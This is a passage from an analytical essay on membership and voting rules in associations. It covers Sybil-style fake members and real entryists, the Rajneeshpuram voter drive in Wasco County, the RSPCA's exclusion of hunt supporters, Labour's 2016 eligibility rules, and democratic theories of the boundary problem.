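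The founders also have to predict how applicants will vote. If there is a chance *p* that these four will vote for a club of 19, admitting them under majority rule is worth 60 − 45*p* to each of the four cautious founders over ten years. That is less than 40 once *p* exceeds 44%, so the founders may reject four people on suspicion alone, even if those people would have been content with nine members. Someone operating a fake applicant has an easier time, because they can have it express the views the founders hope to hear and then vote differently later.

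### Do people say what they think?

All these lists depend on people reporting their opinions truthfully. Samet and Schmeidler show that honesty is a member's best strategy if their wish to include someone never depends on who else is on the list. This holds under any rule that is monotonic and fully independent, including all of Samet and Schmeidler's rules, because naming someone can only help that person get in and affects nobody else. Cho and Saporiti describe the whole family of rules that reward honesty, are efficient and treat equals equally, a family that includes the consent rules.

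Ann's decision to keep Ben out until year three breaks this condition. She likes him, but whether she wants him in the club depends on whether he will bring Cara. Once members can vote on later members, their opinion of one applicant depends on their opinion of the next, and the argument for honesty no longer holds.

The core-based rules have the same problem even in a single round. Under the consensus-start rule, Ann brings in Cara by naming Ben. If Ann wants to avoid Cara, she can leave Ben off her list, but then neither Ben nor Cara gets in. She then shares the association with Eve alone.

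These rules may not be false-name-proof even when no one can gain by voting dishonestly. If admission takes two votes, for example, Dan gains nothing by lying but can get in by voting for himself under two names.

### Whose opinions, and about how many people?

A collective identity function starts with a society in which every member can state an opinion. Dimitrov and colleagues point out that their method needs no designated founders, since opinions determine who is in the core, but someone still has to decide whose opinions to collect.

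In the village, the choice of whose opinions to count matters more than the choice among several of the rules. Suppose the association counted the five genuine villagers' opinions about everyone, but Fay's and Gus's only about themselves. The consent, majority and consensus-start rules would all exclude the fakes and keep every genuine member. Only the liberal and liberal-start rules would admit the fakes. However, the association could do this only if it already had a list of five trusted people, which is most of what it was trying to find.

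The models also assume that every name on the list of candidates is a different person. Suppose the villagers suspect that Fay and Gus are the same woman under two names. They are willing to admit her once but disagree about which name is real. Ann and Ben vote for Fay, Cara and Dan vote for Gus, and Fay and Gus each vote for both. Fay and Gus each get four votes out of seven, so majority rule admits both, although no genuine villager wanted to admit more than one.

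An independent rule cannot prevent this, because Fay's admission depends only on the opinions about Fay, not on those about Gus. Samet and Schmeidler prove that a rule with full independence and symmetry either can produce every possible list or always gives the same answer, admitting everyone or no one, so it cannot enforce "one of these two, but not both". They make the point about committees with a fixed number of seats, where voters have to compare candidates with one another. An association that suspects a duplicate must also compare the candidates, and settle whether the two names belong to one person before it votes on either.

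## Real people who join to win a vote

The 41 people from the next village who join before the vote on selling the hall would pass even a perfect identity check, but the association may still not want them.

Entry conditions are less effective against real people than against fake members. Someone who runs 41 fake members has to pay the £20 fee 41 times, but 41 real recruits pay it only once each, and those who care about the hall may think it worth paying. A higher voting threshold works against both, but a group that raises it to resist recruits also makes its own decisions harder to pass, even though it chose to admit those people.

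Joining a group to change the outcome of a vote is not in itself an attack, since everyone who votes wants to affect the outcome and recruiting supporters is ordinary politics. People who complain of entryism usually also object that the newcomers vote on someone's orders, lied to get in, will leave before the decision takes effect, or oppose the group's purpose. These objections carried different weight in disputes over an American county, an English charity and a British political party.

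### A county election in Oregon

In the early 1980s followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh founded a commune, Rajneeshpuram, on a ranch in Wasco County, Oregon. From 1982 dozens of them moved to the nearby town of Antelope, which had about 50 residents, and voted there. Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election* recounts how they took control of the town council from the original residents and renamed the town Rajneesh.

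The county was a larger target. According to *A Strange but True Tale of Voter Fraud and Bioterrorism* (Keyes, 2014), the commune wanted building permits that county officials were reluctant to grant, but its followers made up less than a tenth of the county's 21,000 people. A police log from the time, *Rajneeshpuram* (1984), gives the number of registered voters as about 12,000 and records a plan to bring in 7,000 people by January. If all 7,000 newcomers had voted together, they could have outvoted the existing electorate if fewer than 58% of its members turned out.

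In September 1984 the commune began busing in homeless people from cities across the United States, offering them free room and board. It denied that it wanted their votes. Estimates of how many came range from about 3,000 (Associated Press, *Wasco clerk rejects new voters*, 1984) to more than 4,000 (Houtz, 1984). Many soon left.

At the time, Oregon let people register as late as election day. A voter had to be an adult citizen and county resident who had lived in the state for at least 20 days. On 10 October, 27 days before the election, the county clerk rejected all new registrations and gave every applicant a hearing. The state planned to hire 50 lawyers to examine the applications. The hardest question was whether an applicant intended to stay in the county. According to *Wasco voter registration scrutinized* (Berns, 1984), Oregon's secretary of state, Norma Paulus, thought the courts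 had given too little guidance on this. Her office drew up its own criteria, including where applicants lived and worked and their past involvement in the community.

The New Republic's *Bhagwan's Biggest Gamble*, adapted from a hostile 1985 magazine article, reports that the commune delivered more than 3,000 registration cards. About 200 applicants attended the first hearing, and officials accepted 14. Nobody from the commune came to the second hearing. A federal judge had meanwhile denied the commune an injunction, and the commune withdrew its candidates. Only 249 of its residents voted on election day. The article's one apparent Sybil is a would-be candidate whom officials found registered in two places under two names.

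Some accounts suggest that the newcomers were not free to vote as they liked. Keyes writes that they could stay only if they voted for the commune's candidates, and The New Republic reports claims that the commune withheld food and bedding from people who refused to register. If so, one person's wishes would have decided thousands of votes, as with the Idena accounts whose operators held the keys. Commune members also attacked existing voters. They contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella to test a plan to keep opponents away from the polls, and 751 people fell ill.

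The residency test concerned only whether an applicant meant to stay, not coercion or poisoning, so officials could apply it to both sides. Opponents of the commune had planned to register several thousand people from elsewhere in Oregon, according to the Associated Press's *Rajneesh foes sustain efforts* (1984), and only 19 of the first 174 hearing notices went to residents of Rajneeshpuram. But an intention to stay is hard to prove or disprove. Someone who used to sleep on the street and now has a bed and three meals a day may have a better reason to stay than most people who move house.

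### Hunters in an animal charity

The Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA) campaigned for a law against hunting with hounds. Several groups responded by encouraging supporters of hunting to join the charity and reverse its policy. The RSPCA asked the High Court whether it could refuse membership to people likely to campaign against the policy. It also proposed an automatic two-year exclusion for anyone in certain categories that suggested sympathy with the groups' campaigns.

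Law Gazette's *Charities* reports Mr Justice Lightman's judgment of January 2001. The applicants had relied partly on free speech, but Lightman held that the freedom at stake was the charity's own freedom of association, under Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights. That freedom allows a group to exclude people whose membership it honestly believes would damage its interests.

Lightman nevertheless rejected the automatic scheme. It would have excluded some people whom nobody could have objected to if they had known the full facts, and a charity that depends on public support needs a reputation for fairness. The RSPCA could presume that applicants in the suspect categories were unsuitable, but it had to invite them to explain why it should admit them anyway. According to a summary of the case, *Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals v Attorney-General*, rejected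 applicants should also have a right to a review.

According to The Independent, the ruling allowed the charity to veto 500 applications. Its council later ended the membership of Richard Meade, a former Olympic rider who ran a group that encouraged hunt supporters to join. A spokesman said the group aimed to change the policy on hunting "rather than to further animal welfare".

Meade saw no conflict between hunting and animal welfare, and argued in Horse & Hound's *"Animal welfare needs country people", says Richard Meade* that the cause needed people from the countryside. The charity's purpose was animal welfare, and supporters of a hunting ban held one view of what that required. The council had to assume its own answer to the question the hunters wanted to reopen in order to decide that they did not share the charity's purpose. An association can reasonably refuse people who want to destroy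 it, but members who favour its present policy will often see a threat to the policy as a threat to the association.

Meade expected the RSPCA to ask applicants to confirm that animal welfare was their main interest. Such a declaration won't stop applicants who are willing to lie, or hunters who sincerely consider animal welfare their main interest.

### Labour's registered supporters

In 2014 the British Labour Party opened its leadership elections to people who had not joined the party. These "registered supporters" had to declare support for Labour values, appear on the public electoral roll and pay a fee. The party's general secretary, Iain McNicol, later explained that the electoral roll was used to confirm applicants' identities and addresses. This guarded against fake applicants, but most of the later controversy concerned real people.

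The Institute for Government reports that 105,000 people paid the £3 fee to vote as registered supporters in Labour's 2015 leadership election. Jeremy Corbyn, a left-wing candidate with little support among Labour's members of parliament, won nearly 84% of their votes, according to an LSE analysis. PoliticsHome reports that the low fee led to claims of left-wing entryism. Based on the party's published figures, however, Corbyn would still have won just over half of the first-preference votes if registered supporters had been excluded.

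In June 2016 Labour's members of parliament passed a motion of no confidence in Corbyn by 172 votes to 40, and a challenger came forward on 11 July. The next day the party's National Executive Committee changed the conditions for voting.

| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for registered supporters | £3 | £25 |
| Time allowed for registering | Until two days before ballot papers went out | 48 hours in July |
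| Latest date for joining as a member with a vote | 12 August, two days before ballot papers went out | 12 January, six months before the committee met |
| Corbyn's share of registered supporters' votes | Nearly 84% | 70% |

The party had grown from 388,407 members in January 2016 to 515,000 in July, and nearly all the newcomers had joined after the 23 June referendum on leaving the European Union. The six-month rule denied about a quarter of the members a vote. Until 13 July, the party's website had told prospective members that they would be able to vote in leadership elections.

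McNicol gave three reasons for the rule. Six months' membership would show that people had joined out of commitment to the party and not just to choose a candidate. The party also feared that some had joined in 2015 only to vote or to subvert the election, and it had struggled to vet so many late applicants.

Five new members sued and won in the High Court. In *Evangelou v McNicol*, Hickinbottom (2016) treated the party's rule book as a contract among its members. The rules gave members a vote and allowed the committee to define "precise eligibility criteria". Hickinbottom read this as a power to decide how to identify a member, not to exclude a quarter of them. He ruled that the committee could also set a "freeze date" for the list of voters, but not one in the past.

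Four days later the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the decision. In *Christine Evangelou and others v Iain McNicol*, Beatson (2016) explained that the clause on eligibility criteria expressly gave the committee the power it had used. The claimants sought permission to appeal to the Supreme Court but did not get it. Corbyn's campaign complained that nearly 130,000 people had been denied a vote the party had told them they would have (Left Foot Forward, *Court of Appeal backs Labour NEC excluding 130000 new members*, 2016), but he still won the election.

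Both courts ruled only on what the contract meant, not on whether the newcomers had done anything wrong. In its rule book, the party condemns recruiting large numbers of "paper members", which it defines as people who have no wish to take part except at the behest of others who want to manipulate the party. Someone who joins by choice to vote for a favourite candidate, and never attends a meeting, is not a paper member by this definition. A six-month wait excludes both kinds of people, along with those who joined in June and meant to stay for life.

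Many of the supporters of 2015 later became full members of the party, according to LSE, which is some evidence against the charge that they had only a temporary interest in it. This partly explains why Corbyn's share among registered supporters fell in 2016, since some of his keenest backers were now voting as members.

### A vote on who may vote

Suppose the village association holds a vote to settle whether the 41 newcomers can vote on the sale of the hall. The newcomers and the 30 existing members who favour the sale vote yes, and the other 70 existing members vote no. If only existing members' votes count, the newcomers are excluded by 70 to 30. If the newcomers' votes count too, they are included by 71 to 70. The vote can't settle the dispute because its result depends on whether the newcomers are allowed to take part in it.

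This is the boundary problem, which the political theorist Frederick Whelan set out in *Prologue: Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem* (1983). A group can use democratic procedures to make decisions once it exists, but not to create itself. Whelan concluded that democratic theory can't solve this problem by itself. Later theorists have replied that, although no vote can settle who should belong to the group, the reasons for valuing democracy might.

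Robert Goodin takes this approach in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Put in steps, the argument is:

1. People should have a say in collective decisions because those decisions affect their interests.
2. An interest deserves the same weight whether or not its holder is already on the list of voters.
3. Therefore everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a vote on it.

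Who is affected depends on what the group decides. If the association sells the hall, a playgroup from the next village loses its room, but if the sale fails, nothing changes for the playgroup. So whether its parents are affected depends on the result, which may depend on whether they vote. Goodin avoids this circularity by counting everyone who might be affected by any decision the group could make, and accepts that this would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything.

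Whelan had already objected that a principle of affected interests needs a new electorate for every question, and someone to decide beforehand who is affected. Letting everybody vote avoids that objection but is hardly practical. Goodin therefore treats ordinary electorates as rough approximations, defensible because people who live together usually affect one another most. If a group can't give outsiders a vote, it can limit what it does to them or compensate them. The association might refuse the 41 newcomers a vote but guarantee the playgroup a room.

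Other theorists care less about whom a decision affects than about whom it binds. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), Arash Abizadeh argues from the use of force:

1. Imposing rules on people by force or threats restricts their autonomy.
2. A group may do this only if it justifies the rules to the people under them, through a process in which they can take part.
3. Therefore everyone subject to the rules should have a say in making them.

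This gives a smaller electorate than Goodin's for most laws, but not for laws on immigration. A state uses force to keep foreigners out, so Abizadeh concludes that they too should have a say in how it controls its borders. David Miller, a political philosopher, objects that stopping people from doing one particular thing is different from coercing them. Someone who can't enter one country may still have plenty of other places to live. Abizadeh replies that the state threatens force against anyone who tries to cross, whatever else that person is free to do.

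A third group of theorists starts from communities that already exist. Miller's *Democracy's Domain* (2009) and Sarah Song's *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2012) differ in detail but share this outline:

1. Democracy requires people to treat one another as political equals and to accept decisions they voted against.
2. They are more likely to do so if they trust one another and have institutions that protect their equal rights.
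3. Some existing communities provide these conditions, chiefly nations in Miller's account and states in Song's.
4. Therefore the electorate should normally follow the boundaries of those communities.

But existing boundaries may be unjust. When only men could vote, they could also have said that they trusted one another. Song's account answers this objection because it assumes political equality, which a state violates when it denies the vote to some of its own people. That answer helps only people already inside the state. For those outside, a defender of existing communities can add that trust may grow after admission, which is a reason to admit people gradually.

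### Clubs, counties and the right to refuse

These theories are mainly about states, which people can't easily leave and which claim authority over everyone in a territory. A voluntary association is easier to leave and claims authority only over its members, so some of the theories fit it better than others.

Goodin's principle would give far too many people a vote in most clubs. If being affected earned a vote, hunters would have had an excellent claim to one in the RSPCA, whose policy threatened their sport. But the RSPCA could only campaign for a ban. Parliament would decide, and hunters could vote for its members. The principle is more persuasive when an association itself controls something that outsiders need. If the village has only one hall, people who use it have some claim on the association that owns it, though a guaranteed booking may meet that claim better than a vote.

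The principle that people who must obey a group's rules should have a vote gives a clearer result. A club's rules bind its members, so members should have votes and strangers need not. This supports the new Labour members of 2016, who paid subscriptions and were bound by the rule book, more than the applicants the RSPCA turned away. The party could reply that the members had agreed to a contract that allowed the committee to make them wait for a vote. That reply is weaker if the party had told people that joining would give them a vote.

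Existing membership is the easiest principle to apply to a club, where a common purpose takes the place of a common nationality. It also fits the usual argument for freedom of association, which is that people with an unpopular view can organise around it only if they can keep out the majority who reject it. If 60 anglers could join a club of 50 vegetarians and vote to serve fish, the vegetarians would no longer have a club of their own.

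Members who lose such a vote can leave and start again, which citizens usually can't do as easily, but they lose the hall, the bank account and the name that people know. Similarly, a rejected chess player can found another club, but someone refused by the only hospital charity in a region has nowhere comparable to go. The right to refuse people is therefore strongest for small groups with many alternatives, and weaker for a group that holds a scarce resource or exercises public power.

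*Leadership elections* (Johnston, 2026) explains that when the UK Labour Party is in office, its new leader becomes prime minister. Labour still has good reason to want its supporters to choose its leader, but the choice affects everyone in the country, so the party can't defend its rules on who may vote in quite the same way a chess club could.

Wasco County had no right to choose its residents. Like any county, it couldn't refuse people because it disliked their guru, their politics or their plans for a ranch, and could ask only whether they lived there and meant to stay. The village association can reject 41 people for wanting to sell the hall if its rules allow it, but a county would have to count their votes if they moved in.

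### Exclusion on a pretext

The people who decide whether newcomers are suspicious are often the ones the newcomers would vote out, and they can gain a good deal by excluding them. Suppose a candidate is supported by 45% of a party's established members and 70% of its newcomers, who are all real people and make up a quarter of the membership. The candidate wins with just over 51% if everyone votes, but loses if the newcomers can't.

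The same rule may be an honest defence against fake members or a pretext for excluding opponents. A committee can announce a passport check a week before a vote, knowing that most of the new members are students without passports, or search for duplicates only among people who joined through a rival's campaign. The motive is hard to prove from outside, but people can check whether the rule fits its stated purpose and applies to both sides.

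Labour's 2016 rules were poorly suited to the committee's stated aim of getting evidence of commitment. Someone who had never belonged to the party could get a vote by paying £25 in the 48-hour window. A member who had joined in June and was paying a monthly subscription had to pay the same £25 to vote, and members under 18 didn't have that option. Hickinbottom remarked that the logic of the fee was "perhaps not obvious". New Statesman observed that the exclusion left Corbyn's critics open to "the charge of desperate measures", but this doesn't show that the committee acted in bad faith, and the judge had no evidence about which candidate the rule helped.

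Officials in Wasco County treated applicants more equally, since the clerk rejected every new registration, whichever side the applicant was on. The commune still called the policy bigotry, and it had some grounds for suspicion, because Paulus barred its most prominent spokeswoman from the news conference about the hearings, citing her abusive language. In *Letter to Norma Paulus alleging unfair voting practices at Rajneeshpuram* (Sangeet, 1984), the commune's own attorney asked the state to enforce the law against fraudulent registrations. The policy also meant that genuine new residents with no interest in the dispute had to attend a hearing to vote.

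One safeguard, from the RSPCA judgment, is for a group to tell people why it suspects them and let them answer before it decides. This takes time, which Lightman thought was worth spending. It is manageable with 500 applications, but 130,000 at ten minutes each would take more than 21,000 hours, or about 12 people working full-time for a year, so large groups can't rely on individual judgments alone.

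An appeal protects applicants only if it is heard by someone other than the people who refused them. Under the Charity Commission's model rules, the same trustees hear it. Outside supervision may also cover less than it appears to. Labour's rules required an independent scrutineer to approve the election timetable and the procedure for listing voters. Electoral Reform Services approved both in 2016, but said it could comment only on whether the arrangements were practical, not on their merits.

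A standing rule keeps a committee from picking its electorate and takes less work than a hearing for every applicant. According to Johnston, Labour's rule book now requires voters in a leadership election to have been members continuously for six months before the party announces the timetable. The party abolished the registered supporter category in 2021. Unlike the members who joined in June 2016, a person who joins today can find out from the rules when they will be able to vote.

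A fixed rule can still be stricter than necessary. In 1986 Oregon's voters approved a constitutional amendment that closed registration 20 days before each election, largely in response to the events in Wasco County. The American Civil Liberties Union of Oregon opposed it as unnecessary. The Bend Bulletin's *Oregon election law's Rajneeshee hangover* (2018) points out that the original scheme had failed under the old law, and that the deadline still stops people from registering in the last weeks before an election. The amendment applies to everybody, but it mostly excludes people who have just moved or who notice late that an election is coming.

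A group can also check for fake members separately from judging members' opinions. The villagers who suspected that Fay and Gus were one woman needed somebody to compare faces and documents. That person did not have to know how Fay or Gus would vote on the hall, and the association would have had more reason to trust the answer if the checker didn't know.
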